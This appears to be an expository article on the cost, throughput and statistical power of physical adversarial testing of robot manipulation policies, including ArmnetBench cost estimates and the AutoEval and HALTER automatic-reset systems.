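# Cost, throughput and statistical power of physical adversarial robot testing

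## Adversarial trials on physical robots and the questions they answer

In physical adversarial testing, people disturb a real robot while it works by moving the object it is reaching for, nudging its arm or blocking its goal, and record whether it still completes the task. The test evaluates the robot's policy, the learned program that controls its movements. Engineers train many current policies on recordings of people steering the robot through a task, and these recordings mostly show the task going well. A policy trained this way can work reliably when undisturbed but fail once something shifts. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in simulation for one vision-language-action policy, a type that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policy completed 91.3% of ordinary episodes and 56.3% of episodes with a single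 disturbance.

A simulator can repeat such a test thousands of times overnight. On a physical robot, a person has to set up the scene, disturb it, judge the outcome and reset it for each trial, so researchers usually run only tens of trials. Whether a few dozen are enough depends on what the tester wants to know.

### One trial from start to finish

In an adversarial trial, a robot arm might try to pick up a cup from a table while a tester slides the cup away as the gripper closes.

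The tester first puts the cup at one of a set of prepared positions, sends the arm to its home pose and checks the scene against a reference picture. For this check, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend image overlays or marks in the scene, because sunlight or a changed background can alter a policy's performance even when a person doesn't notice the difference. The tester then gives the policy its instruction and starts it. Each attempt, from a prepared scene to success, failure or time-out, is called a rollout or trial. It becomes an adversarial trial when the tester intervenes to provoke a failure.

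The instruction "Slide the cup as the gripper closes" doesn't specify the direction, distance or exact moment, all of which affect how hard the trial is. Moving the cup early only tests whether the robot can grasp it in a new place, while moving it after the fingers have closed tests whether the grip can withstand a pull. The closest published match is *Grasp-MPC* (Yamada, Murali and colleagues, 2025), which presents a grasping policy that keeps correcting the gripper's path from depth-camera data. The researchers moved the object only after the arm had reached a waiting pose about 10 cm short of the grasp. The arm succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, six with each of five objects. A simulator can control the timing more tightly and repeatably than a human hand can. Shin and colleagues used one to centre their disturbances on the grasp, on average 3.3 simulation steps before it.

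Trials need a written scoring rule because observers disagree without one. Three researchers on Kress-Gazit and colleagues' team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success. Yamada and colleagues defined success as lifting the object and bringing the arm home without dropping it, so a robot that picks up a cup on its second attempt but drops it on the way back has failed.

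Trials that put a tester's hand in the workspace also raise a question of safety. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of robots working beside people, scores every step on whether the robot completed the manipulation, whether it kept to the agreed order or cue, and whether it avoided touching the person or anything the person was holding. A robot that secures the cup by closing its gripper on the tester's fingers should fail. But the third criterion, applied literally, would also fail a robot that caught the sliding cup while the tester was still holding it, so this rule for cooperative work needs rewriting before it can be used in an adversarial test.

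Finally, the tester resets the trial by returning the cup and the arm to an allowed starting state. Some trials end in unplanned ways, such as when the cup rolls off the table or the tester slides it too late. In their simulated test, Shin and colleagues used a rule to exclude irreversible cases, including objects leaving the workspace, severe occlusion and physical damage. Testers need to set such a rule before the first trial, because if they decide case by case after seeing the outcome, they can discard real failures as "invalid trials".

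### Can it fail, how often, and compared with what

People run adversarial trials on physical robots to learn whether a policy can fail in a particular way at all, how often it fails, or whether one policy is more robust than another. They do not always say which of these questions they are trying to answer.

One clear recording is enough to show that a failure or a recovery can happen. If the gripper closes on air and the arm then moves to the shelf empty, the engineers know that the policy does not always notice a missing cup, and they can start looking for the cause. *ARSTAG* (2026), which describes a system for generating robot training data, includes pictures of an operator moving the target and the robot grasping it again. The paper labels these in its captions as selected, qualitative examples and rightly keeps them separate from the 40-trial evaluation behind its success rate.

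The same recording says very little about the failure rate, meaning the probability that a rollout fails under a stated distribution of conditions. Suppose the tester runs a single trial and the robot fails. A policy that fails nine times in ten would usually produce that result, but a policy that fails one time in twenty would produce it too, one time in twenty. The evidence gets weaker still if the tester was hunting. Someone who tries forty slides in different directions and keeps the film of the one that worked has found a real weakness, but unless the other thirty-nine attempts are on record there is no denominator. (Nor does the asymmetry run the other way: an unbroken row of successes never proves that a failure is impossible.)

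Testing one policy can't establish which of two is more robust, because a failure of policy A doesn't show whether policy B would have survived the same slide. Yamada and colleagues ran the moving-object test only on their own policy because the baseline they had used elsewhere plans its grasp once and, by design, cannot react. That is a reasonable reason to leave it out, but without another reactive policy for comparison, the 60% result is evidence only that their policy often adapts.

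A fair comparison also needs comparable disturbances, which are harder to arrange than comparable starting scenes. Two policies may approach the cup at different speeds, so a slide three seconds after the start could catch one in mid-approach and the other with its fingers already closed. It seems better to trigger the slide by the gripper's position than by elapsed time. The tester's expectations can also bias the results, since a person who knows which policy is new may unintentionally push more gently when testing it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise alternating the policies within one session, without the evaluator knowing which one is running.

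Results also depend on what information the policy has about the disturbance. Shin and colleagues proposed a recovery method that raised the disturbed policy's success rate from 56.3% to 74.0%, but the experimenters had timed the method to switch on at the moment of the disturbance. When the method had to detect the disturbance from the robot's own joint readings, the success rate was 64.4%. More than half of the apparent gain therefore depended on timing information that a robot facing a real tester would not have.

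### Trials as draws

Statisticians estimate a rate or make a comparison from a handful of outcomes by treating trials as draws from a fixed distribution. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) state the usual assumption for robot tests, that every trial's starting conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome then behaves like the toss of a biased coin with unknown bias. The result of one trial does not alter the chances in the next, and the failure probability is the same in every trial.

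Suppose the tester slides the cup in ten trials and the robot recovers every time. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above zero. A robot with a true failure rate of 26% would still recover in all ten trials about 5% of the time, so 26% is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the whole test were repeated many times, bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below 26%.

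Suppose the tester runs ten trials each on policies A and B, and declares B more robust if it has at least two fewer failures. If both policies have a true failure rate of 20%, this rule will still favor B about one time in five by chance. Declaring a difference that does not exist is a Type I error, and most researchers tolerate a rate of only 5%. If B really is better, failing in 10% of trials against A's 20%, the rule detects the difference in about 37% of such tests. This is the test's power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. A stricter rule would reduce both Type I errors and power. Once the rule is set to give a tolerable error rate, the main way to increase power is to run more trials.

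Physical testing needs more trials. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 per evaluation setting, which they attribute to the human effort of resetting the scene and the slowness of large policies. Recent papers fall within this range. Song and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition, Yamada and colleagues ran 30, and *ARSTAG* reports 40. Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) tested *HiFun*, a method for teaching robot hands to use tools, with 50 ordinary trials per task but only 20 with perturbations.

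In those 20 trials per task, Huang and colleagues also counted several kinds of perturbation together: new object positions in every task, displacement during the approach in tasks that need careful alignment, and a re-tightened drill chuck in one task. The robot succeeded in 20 of 20 trials on four tasks and in 18 of 20 on the other two, where the failures came from a misaligned drill or from a vial that moved after the hand had lined up with it. Because the trials mixed perturbations, a perfect score does not mean that the robot recovered from a sliding object 20 times, and a bound computed from that score would apply only to the mixture.

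### The tested mix and the mix in use

A failure rate depends on the mix of conditions tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a policy fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each, and it succeeded in 72% of the rollouts. It never failed from three of the arrangements, but succeeded in only three of ten rollouts from the other two. The same policy could have scored 100% or 30%, depending on which arrangements a tester picked.

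Testers choose disturbances for their difficulty, so adversarial trials may differ considerably from the operating distribution, the mix of conditions and disturbances that the robot will meet in use. Suppose a policy fails in 40% of trials when someone moves the object at the last moment, and suppose that this happens in one grasp out of 200 in a given kitchen. These movements would then cause a failure in about one grasp in 500, provided that they resemble the tester's. The adversarial trials can't establish how often objects are moved in the kitchen or whether those movements resemble the tester's, so someone has to observe the kitchen.

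He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, object to relying on adversarial disturbances alone, because a policy may fail under a small disturbance that no real person would produce yet cope well with large movements that people make every day. In simulations of tasks such as scratching a person's itch, they trained artificial human partners to make the robot fail using movements of varying naturalness, and plotted how badly the robot did at each level. Almost any policy fails at the unnatural end of that curve, so developers should worry more about natural-looking movements that still cause failures. The tester with the cup tries one point on such a curve without measuring how natural the movement is, which can show whether a failure is possible but is a poor basis for predicting how often it will happen.

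### A tester who adapts

The assumption of identical draws is doubtful even without an adversary. After a reorganisation of the lab, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested the shirt-folding policy from four of its starting arrangements. It had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from these arrangements, but now it failed all eight. Four of the failures were from arrangements in which it had never failed before. Nobody had changed the policy, and because the starting arrangements matched, the researchers could suspect that something else in the scene had changed.

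Human adversaries strain the assumption of independent, identically distributed trials further, because they learn. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people to make a simulated robot arm lose its grip by pulling the object in one of six directions. One participant pulled outwards until the robot withstood it, and then switched to pulling right. The robot was also learning during these sessions, whereas in a test the policy stays fixed, but any motivated tester would switch in the same way. The chance of failure in trial 15 then depends on what the tester found out in trials 1 to 14, so the trials are neither independent nor identically distributed. Fatigue may have the opposite effect and make late trials easier for the robot. Duan and colleagues gave each participant only one object, to keep learning, tiredness and boredom from distorting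 the comparison between objects.

The size of the effect on hardware remains unclear. Huang and colleagues found that final success rates differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points among three operators, but these operators were training and evaluating the robot, not competing to defeat it.

One remedy is to fix the tester's choices in advance. Song and colleagues used the same human operator throughout and fixed the starting layouts beforehand. In the two tasks where person and robot work side by side, they also fixed the order in which the person picked things up. For the cup, a tester could randomly draw the direction, distance and trigger point of each slide before the session, then follow the list whatever the robot does. This brings the trials much closer to independent draws from the same distribution, but it prevents the tester from using their main skill, which is spotting patterns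 such as the gripper always coming in from the left and sliding the cup accordingly. It makes sense to let the tester improvise when the aim is to discover failures, and to count only the scripted trials towards a failure rate or a comparison.

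## What one trial costs, measured on the ArmnetBench robots

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes in detail what it takes to run thousands of physical trials on cheap robots. It compares seven policies on twelve tabletop tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a tea towel and clipping a cable into a holder. Each policy ran 30 times on each task, for a total of 2,520 rollouts. The paper excludes two because someone had reset the scene incorrectly, and scores the other 2,518 as successful, suboptimal or failed. Nobody disturbed the robots while they worked, so the figures give the cost of an ordinary rollout, and the cost of an adversarial one has to be calculated from them.

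### Three cells and one operator

Each robot stands in a cell, a fixed workspace with cardboard walls, three cameras and a small computer. Two cells each hold one SO-101, a mostly 3D-printed arm, and the third holds two of these arms working together. At mid-2026 US retail prices, the parts cost $359 for a single-arm cell and $477 for the two-arm cell. These totals exclude the shared workstation that runs the policies. They also count each arm at $150, although it comes in a $259 kit with a second arm for steering the first. Buying the full kit raises the cost of a single-arm cell to $468.

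One operator looks after all three cells from a control panel. The arms work without help during a rollout. When one stops, the operator scores the attempt, puts the objects in new random positions and starts the next rollout while the other two arms carry on. The team estimated active operator time (resetting and scoring) at about 10 seconds per rollout, but they did so afterwards and did not measure it during the run. The estimate excludes the time the operator spent watching the cells.

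The recordings offer a rough check on the estimate. The team released 3,718 episodes totaling about 26 hours, an average of 25 seconds each. If a rollout takes 25 seconds and the reset and scoring take 10, each cell needs the operator for 10 of every 35 seconds and three cells need 30, which would leave almost no time for watching. The real rollouts were probably longer, because the team trimmed idle time from the end of every completed task and 600 of the episodes are human demonstrations. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) timed four learned policies on the same type of arm and found median rollouts of 37.5 to 59.1 seconds, excluding resets and scoring. At that length, three cells would keep the operator busy roughly half the time.

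A lab pays its operator for idle time as well as active time. If each cell takes 60 seconds per rollout, including the reset, an operator running three cells completes one rollout every 20 seconds. Each rollout therefore costs 20 seconds of wages, although the operator is active for only 10 of them.

### Reset errors, worn objects and misaligned cameras

Two bad resets out of 2,520 is a very low error rate, but it counts only the mistakes someone noticed. The operators placed objects at random within a set range and did not record the positions, so nobody can check the other resets.

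The eye-drops carton and the velcro in the cable tasks also deteriorated during testing, in which the seven policies together attempted each task 210 times. Replacing a carton costs very little. The more serious problem is that a worn object can make the task easier or harder, so a policy tested late may face a different task from one tested early. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid robots that improve by training on their own rollouts, warns that small differences in hardware wear can change a task's difficulty considerably.

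The cameras caused a similar problem. In one single-arm cell, the front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies, and in the two-arm cell one wrist camera was slightly blurry for the same six. The seventh policy, MolmoAct 2, ran with both cameras in order and still came sixth, with a success rate of 18.9%, but the others might have scored higher with better images. The effect may be small, since the overhead camera still showed the full scene. If the two single-arm cells shared the eight single-arm tasks evenly, the misaligned camera affected about 720 rollouts, and repeating them would take two hours of active operator time. Checking the picture before each session would take far less time, and the team plans such checks for later versions.

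The team set no fixed time limits either, so the operators decided when to give up on a rollout. An operator with two other cells waiting has a reason to give up early, and could record a failure for a rollout that would have succeeded with more time.

### The cost of a rollout as a sum

The cost of a rollout has four parts:

*cost per rollout = wage × active operator time + hourly robot cost × cycle time + wear and breakage + set-up cost ÷ number of rollouts*

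Cycle time is the wall-clock time per rollout, including the reset. The recordings and the team's estimate together suggest it is about 35 seconds. The wage, workstation price, service life, breakage rate and set-up time in the table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the parts of the cost compare.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cents per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $30 an hour, 10 seconds | 8.3 |
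| Robot time | $359 cell and a third of a $3,000 workstation, both lasting 2,500 hours; 35-second cycle | 0.5 |
| Wear and breakage | One repair per 500 rollouts, with a $20 part and half an hour's work | 7.0 |
| Set-up | One hour's work per task, spread over 210 rollouts | 14.3 |
| Total | | 30.1 |

At this rate, all 2,518 rollouts would cost about $760. Robot time would be a small part of that, at just 5 cents per rollout even if the cell and the workstation lasted only 250 hours. About 85% of the total pays for people's time spent on resets, repairs and set-up.

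Set-up is the only part of the cost per rollout that falls as the number of rollouts grows. An hour of set-up adds 14 cents per rollout over 210 rollouts but $1.50 over 20, which is several times all the other costs combined. The operator's cost per rollout does not fall in this way. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which presents a method for moving robot evaluation into simulation, reports that operator time in ordinary physical trials rose roughly in proportion to the number of tasks or trials.

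If a more expensive robot cost $2,000 to repair and needed one repair every 500 rollouts, repairs would add $4 to the cost of each rollout, far more than the operator's 8 cents.

### What the RoboDojo and OpenVLA figures include

Other evaluations report much longer times per rollout, but their times include different things. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed one policy on 18 real-world tasks with three types of two-armed robot, running ten trials per task. The 180 trials took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each. This cycle time covers resetting the scene, the policy's computation and the robot's movements, and the team let even hopeless trials run to completion. The time per trial ranged from 34 seconds for taking apart LEGO to 144 seconds for a food-making task.

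The timing excludes scoring and switching between tasks. In RoboDojo, three evaluators independently score a recording of every trial. If each watched a 40-second recording at normal speed, scoring would take two minutes of human time per trial, longer than the trial itself.

Evaluating OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy, took still more time. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that comparing it with other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and more than 100 hours of human labour. That is roughly 2.4 minutes per rollout, an imprecise figure because both numbers are lower bounds. The hours cover resetting scenes, running the policies and recording the results. Zhou and colleagues note that an evaluator conventionally stays with the robot throughout, so the total probably includes a lot of watching.

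The OpenVLA figure is therefore about 14 times ArmnetBench's 10 seconds, but this doesn't make the ArmnetBench method 14 times as efficient. Some of the gap comes from running three cells at once, which is a real saving. Some comes from leaving the time spent watching out of the 10 seconds, and shorter tasks may also contribute. The published totals are too coarse to separate these effects.

The hours planned for a test depend on which per-trial figure the planner uses. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, budgets about 16 hours for 942 rollouts, at one minute each, excluding repairs and scoring. At the OpenVLA rate, the same rollouts would take about 38 hours of labour.

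RoboDojo lets outside researchers submit policies to its robots over the internet, and RoboArena spreads evaluations across several institutions. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), which presents a system for resetting scenes automatically, argues that both ways of sharing robots raise throughput without lowering the cost of a single rollout, because each rollout still needs a person.

### The cost of changing tasks

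Between tasks, someone has to clear the table, bring out other objects and sometimes move to another robot. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) account for this work by adding a switching cost for every change of task to the total cost of the rollouts. For the OpenVLA results, they set the cost of a rollout at 0.5 units, a change of task at 1 and a change of robot at 3. They chose these values as relative weights and did not measure them.

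With these weights, the total cost depends heavily on the order of the trials. Running 20 rollouts on each of two tasks costs 21 units if the tester finishes one task before starting the other, but 59 units if the tester alternates between them. Anwar and colleagues assign no cost to changing the policy, because it often only means loading different software. A tester comparing two policies can therefore alternate them within each task, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise, and still change tasks only once.

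In an adversarial test, testers also have to switch between disturbances. Sliding the cup to the left in one trial and to the right in the next requires no extra setup. Switching from sliding the cup to blocking the shelf may require another prop and another place for the tester to stand, so it is more like switching tasks. Testers therefore have a reason to group disturbances that need the same equipment and randomise the order only within each group, although wear and fatigue then affect some disturbances more than others.

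Anwar and colleagues also assign the same cost to every rollout on a task, which they acknowledge is a simplification because a failed attempt can leave spilled milk to clean up. A tester trying to make the robot fail will cause more of these messes. But a failure does not always take longer than a success. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured the costs of letting a robot practise placing a cube in a tray without scene resets. Most failed placements ended early, with the cube beside the tray, and only the few that ran to the time limit were expensive.

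### What changes when a person disturbs the robot

One operator can serve three cells during ordinary rollouts by turning to another cell while a robot works. Adversarial rollouts rule this out because the tester has to watch the gripper approach, slide the cup at the right moment and see what the robot does next.

If the tester stays for the whole of an average 25-second ArmnetBench rollout and then spends 10 seconds on the reset and scoring, operator time rises from about 10 to about 35 seconds per rollout. This figure combines an average length with a retrospective estimate, and nobody has timed such trials on these robots. It is probably too low. With the median rollouts in *SO-101 Bench*, the total would be about 48 to 69 seconds, and the tester also needs time to look up each disturbance and record whether it went as planned. Slow policies take even more of the tester's time, and in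 the same benchmark, a system in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol directed one of the learned policies had a median rollout of 197 seconds.

Throughput also falls. With a 35-second cycle, one operator running three cells could complete about 309 ordinary rollouts an hour, while a tester at a single cell could complete about 103 disturbed ones. The other two cells would be idle unless someone else ran them.

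Under the assumptions in the table, the operator's part of the cost would rise from 8 to 29 cents, and the total from 30 to 51 cents. These sums are small, and 20 disturbed trials at 35 seconds each would take only 12 minutes, but covering many combinations takes substantial time. Repeating all of ArmnetBench with one kind of disturbance would take 24.5 hours of a tester's time, compared with 7 hours of active operator time without disturbances. Three kinds would take more than 73 hours.

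Automated resets would help less here than in ordinary testing. They could remove most of the tester's 10 active seconds in an undisturbed rollout, but in a disturbed rollout the tester would still have to be present for the other 25 seconds. A tester could perhaps run two cells by staggering the starts, since sliding a cup takes only a second or two. However, policies vary in how long they take to reach the object, and a tester hurrying between two robots could slide the cup too late or reach towards an arm they have not been watching.

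Hiring more testers can also affect the results, because the tester becomes part of the scene. For trials under familiar conditions, Song and colleagues had their operator wear the colour of clothing that appeared most often in the recordings for each task. A policy that receives images of the tester's arm may behave differently when the sleeve changes. If two testers share the work, each should therefore test every policy, so that a difference between the testers is not mistaken for a difference between the policies.

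Some labs may also want a second person at the emergency stop while the tester's hands are in the workspace, which would double the 35 seconds to 70. This is a reasonable precaution with an unfamiliar policy. In the RoboDojo trials, Chen and colleagues found that one policy, DM0, often moved so erratically that someone had to monitor it closely or intervene, even though nobody was trying to disturb it.

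Many disturbed trials also add no information about robustness, because the robot would have failed anyway. The best policy in *ArmnetBench v0.1* succeeded in only 47.6% of its undisturbed rollouts. At that success rate, a tester would spend about 74 seconds, rather than 35, for each trial in which the disturbance could have caused a failure. On the cable task, none of the seven policies clipped the cable into its holder in 210 attempts. It makes sense to run undisturbed trials first and then disturb only the tasks that the policy usually completes.

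### Breakage under disturbance

A literature search found no direct measurement of tester time or breakage in trials that people disturb. The table's 7 cents for wear and breakage is an assumption even for ordinary rollouts, and the cost could be higher when a tester pulls at the arm or makes it collide with something.

Studies of undisturbed robots give some idea of how hardware deteriorates. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 of a game-playing robot's 20 recorded failures to hardware, such as a gripper that closed inconsistently, and the other nine to perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation in a day, which is about 570 rollouts at 35 seconds each. A session of 20 disturbed trials would end long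 before then, though the threshold could be quite different for another robot or for one that people keep pushing.

The robot in *Practice Is Not Free* needed someone to re-seat a wrist link after the first two of five sessions. The study uses the distance that the joints travel as a stand-in for motor wear, but has not yet related it to motor current or temperature. This measure would be particularly unreliable in an adversarial test, because a tester who holds the arm back puts a load on the motors while the joints barely move. Collisions can also make motors fail, and Zhou and colleagues programmed their system to restart the motors when this happens.

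At the repair cost assumed in the table, breakage would cost as much as the tester's time if one disturbed rollout in 120 led to a repair, instead of one in 500. A single lab would struggle to tell these rates apart, because even at one in 120, a campaign of 60 trials would have about a 60% chance of ending without a repair. Several labs would need to pool their repair logs to get a usable estimate.

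## Automatic scene resets in AutoEval and HALTER

Most of the cost of a physical trial is people's time, and they spend a good part of it putting objects back where they started. Some researchers have trained robots to do this themselves. AutoEval, which Zhou and colleagues built for short tasks such as opening a drawer, resets the scene and scores the rollouts, so a robot can keep testing policies overnight. HALTER, the system in *From Rollout to Reset*, does the same for tasks with several steps. Both teams ran their tests on undisturbed rollouts. A tester who disturbs the scene, for example by sliding a cup, needs to know how reliable either system's resets and scores are, and whether they stay reliable after the disturbance.

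### One AutoEval trial

In an AutoEval trial, the policy under test attempts the task from an allowed starting state. It runs for at most a fixed number of steps (70 for the drawer, 80 for folding a cloth, 100 for moving a plastic eggplant between a sink and a basket), so no operator has to decide when to end the trial. The success classifier then checks a camera image of the final scene. This classifier is a vision-language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to answer yes or no to a question such as "is the drawer open?"

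Next, a separate learned policy undoes what the first one did, for instance by closing the drawer. A classifier checks a new image, and if the drawer is still open, the reset policy tries again. After about three failed resets in a row, or a motor fault that restarting does not fix, the software messages an on-call operator.

Software also keeps the arm inside a fixed volume and caps the effort of each joint, so that a bad policy cannot make the arm press hard enough to damage the scene. Zhou and colleagues taped the drawer and the cloth to the table, and covered one sink with thin plastic wrap to stop the gripper jamming in it. These fixtures probably improve reliability a lot, because a taped drawer cannot fall to the floor.

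For each new scene, a person collects about 1,000 images to train the classifier by steering the arm by hand and saving frames, which takes less than ten minutes. The reset policy needs 50 to 100 demonstrations, which usually take less than two hours to collect. Zhou and colleagues use the classifier and reset policy only once both work correctly more than 95% of the time. If the classifier falls short, they collect images it misclassified and retrain it. Setting up a scene takes one to three hours of a person's time, and less than five hours in total including training.

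Whether that effort saves time overall depends on how long a person would otherwise spend on each trial. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a human evaluator would need about 16 hours for the trials that AutoEval completes in 19, or roughly 86 seconds of the evaluator's time per trial. At that rate, it takes about 125 trials to make up for three hours of set-up. At the 10 seconds per trial that the ArmnetBench team estimated for their operator, it takes 1,080 trials, five times as many as each ArmnetBench task received.

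Other teams have avoided training a special reset policy. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) grouped tasks so that the end of one was the start of another. For example, after a robot puts a gear on its shaft, the next trial can be taking it off, which resets the scene for the first task. The robot spends no time on separate resets, but the starting states depend on how well the previous policies did, which complicates comparisons. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot starts from a fixed pose once and then works continuously in whatever scene it has left. If its joints barely move for two seconds, software overrides the policy and opens the gripper for one second. This keeps the robot running, but it also frees the robot from a failure that a tester might want to count.

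### A day of testing without an operator

In a 24-hour run on the drawer scene, AutoEval completed about 850 episodes and needed a person three times. Each time, the operator only had to check the objects, sometimes move the arm, and press a button. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 500 episodes a day. Longer tasks would explain part of the difference, since at the same pace the robot could complete about 600 of the 100-step sink episodes.)

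Testing time is lost while an idle robot waits for someone to answer the message. Zhou and colleagues assume that an operator responds within half an hour on average by day but takes eight hours at night, and calculate that about 19 of the 24 hours would be usable. They estimate three minutes of human effort, excluding set-up, which is more than 99% less than the 16 hours needed by hand. With three hours of set-up included, the saving on the first day is about 81%, and it rises as the same scene stays in use.

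Zhou and colleagues checked AutoEval's scores against human-run tests of six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts for each combination. The average correlation was 0.942, and AutoEval rarely changed the ranking of the policies. This is good evidence that AutoEval can tell a strong policy from a weak one, but weaker evidence that any single success rate is accurate, because the policies ranged from never succeeding to almost always succeeding, and a scorer that rated them all ten points too high would still correlate perfectly.

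The detailed counts suggest that AutoEval did overreport success. It recorded 408 successes in 1,500 rollouts, compared with 379 in the human-run tests. The two counts differed for 12 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, and AutoEval's was higher in ten of them. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where AutoEval recorded 12 successes out of 50 for one policy, Open π0, and the human-run test recorded three. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the paper describes the two sets of rollouts as separate.

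A closer look at 50 trials of the eggplant task supports this. AutoEval made three errors, all false successes, and in all three trials the reset had failed. The task is to put the eggplant in the sink, so if the reset leaves it there, the next policy can pass without doing anything.

Many episodes in the same run also ended in a motor failure after the arm hit something. AutoEval reran those episodes and left the originals out of the results. That is reasonable for measuring skill on a robot whose cheap motors often cut out, but the reported rate then applies only to episodes without a motor failure.

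### Overheated motors

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scores stay stable by running Open π0 on the drawer-opening task nine times in a row, with 50 trials per run, over about 11 hours. The success rate varied within about 10% for the first seven runs, which they regard as normal for robot tests, and began to fall after about eight hours.

They attribute the fall to overheated motors in the arm, a WidowX that costs less than $3,500, and now let the motors cool for 20 minutes after every six hours of work. The pauses take up about 5% of the day. The team tested two policies on three tasks, then repeated the tests two months and about 200 hours of operation later. No success rate had changed by more than six percentage points. The cause of the fall therefore seems to have been temporary, which fits overheating better than permanent wear.

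Drift of this kind means the trials no longer come from one distribution. Alternating the policies protects the comparison between them, but the drift still affects each policy's absolute rate.

### Why longer tasks need more than one reset policy

A drawer that starts closed can end up open, closed or partly open, and one reset policy can learn to handle all of these. A longer task can end in many more ways. In one of HALTER's tasks, a robot opens a drawer, puts a lemon inside and closes it again. The robot might fail to open the drawer, drop the lemon on the table or leave the drawer open, and each result needs a different reset.

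The number of ways a scene can end up multiplies with each object. If a lemon and a strawberry can each be on a plate, on the table or in a drawer, and the drawer can be open or closed, there are 18 possible arrangements. *From Rollout to Reset* used 30 to 40 demonstrations per kind of ending to train a single reset policy, so covering all 18 at that rate would take 540 to 720 demonstrations.

HALTER instead learns short skills and combines them. Its library for the drawer scene has six skills: opening the drawer, closing it, and returning each fruit from either of two places. At 30 to 50 demonstrations per skill, the library needs 180 to 300 in total. The saving in the experiment was smaller, at 24% less demonstration data, because the single reset policies covered only selected endings.

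HALTER needs the location of every object to choose the right skills. Every two seconds during the rollout, it detects the objects in depth-camera images, calculates their 3D positions and applies geometric rules to determine which object is on, in or under another. It records this as a scene graph, a list of objects and relations such as "lemon on plate". Because the cameras can't see a lemon inside a closed drawer, HALTER records the graph throughout the rollout and keeps the last known position of any object that disappears from view.

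A large language model then reads the sequence of graphs, scores the rollout by the share of steps completed, and writes a reset plan. For a lemon in a closed drawer, the plan would be to open the drawer, put the lemon back on its plate, and close the drawer. HALTER checks the graph after each skill and stops if the expected change is missing, since the later skills would start from the wrong scene. It checks the whole arrangement at the end and requests human help if that check fails.

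When the researchers gave the language model camera images instead of the graph, the share of restored scenes in the lemon task fell from 88% to 72%. Updating the graph too seldom had a larger effect, reducing the share to 48% at the slowest rate tested.

### The comparison over 100 episodes

*From Rollout to Reset* compares three automatic methods on four tasks, running each method for 25 episodes per task. One is the researchers' own version of AutoEval, with a single reset policy per task. Another keeps HALTER's planner but replaces the learned skills with conventional motion planning, which picks a grasp and then follows a fixed path.

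| Method | Scenes restored | Episodes needing a person | Operator time | Reported time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reset | – | 100 | 88 min | 53 s |
| AutoEval's method | 52% | 46 | 44 min | 104 s |
| HALTER with motion planning | 65% | 34 | 29 min | 137 s |
| HALTER | 76% | 25 | 24 min | 121 s |

HALTER's lead over AutoEval's method is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Its lead over motion planning is only about 1.7 standard errors and depends on the task. When the robot had to cook a carrot in a stock pot, motion planning restored 72% of the scenes, HALTER 48% and AutoEval's method 16%.

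HALTER and the trained reset policies differed most clearly on three new tasks that used the same objects but had different goals. HALTER restored 75% of these scenes without any new demonstrations, though someone still had to write a few reference cases for each task. The reset policies trained for the old tasks restored 1%, as one would expect from a policy that has learned a single sequence of movements. Changing a test after automating it can therefore mean retraining the reset policy.

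On its own taped drawer, AutoEval needed a person to step in three times in about 850 episodes, so the result for its method in this comparison doesn't mean that the original system fails half the time. The version tested here also used HALTER's language model for scoring and checking instead of AutoEval's specially trained classifiers. The comparison shows that a single reset policy works poorly on longer tasks, which AutoEval never claimed to handle.

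Bad resets that the system misses may matter more than those that need a person. HALTER's final check was wrong in nine of 100 episodes. There were 24 failed resets, and the system called for a person 25 times. If it called exactly when its check reported a problem, it accepted four bad scenes and rejected five good ones. The same calculation implies that AutoEval's method accepted 12 bad scenes and rejected ten good ones. Both methods accepted bad scenes at a far higher rate than people noticed them in ArmnetBench, where they found two bad resets in total.

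### What the 53 seconds for a manual reset covers

According to the table, HALTER takes more than twice as long per episode as a person. The person's time of 53 seconds appears to cover only the reset, although *From Rollout to Reset* defines it as wall-clock seconds per episode, which should include the rollout. The paper calculates operator time by multiplying the number of interventions by the time for one manual reset, and 100 episodes at 53 seconds each come to 88 minutes, the operator time it gives for manual resets.

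The paper doesn't state this, and the operator may instead have stood by during the rollouts, with that time counted as well. It also doesn't state whether HALTER's 121 seconds includes the rollout. HALTER adds 68 seconds to each episode if both figures cover the same things, and less if only its own figure includes the rollout. In either case, the 53 seconds should not be compared with RoboDojo's 67 seconds per trial, which covers both the reset and the rollout.

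The reduction in operator time, from 88 minutes to 24, is also partly an assumption. The estimate includes the time to put the scene right but not the time to notice the message, walk over and work out what went wrong. Those steps are quick for someone sitting next to the robot, but could take someone in another building longer than the reset itself.

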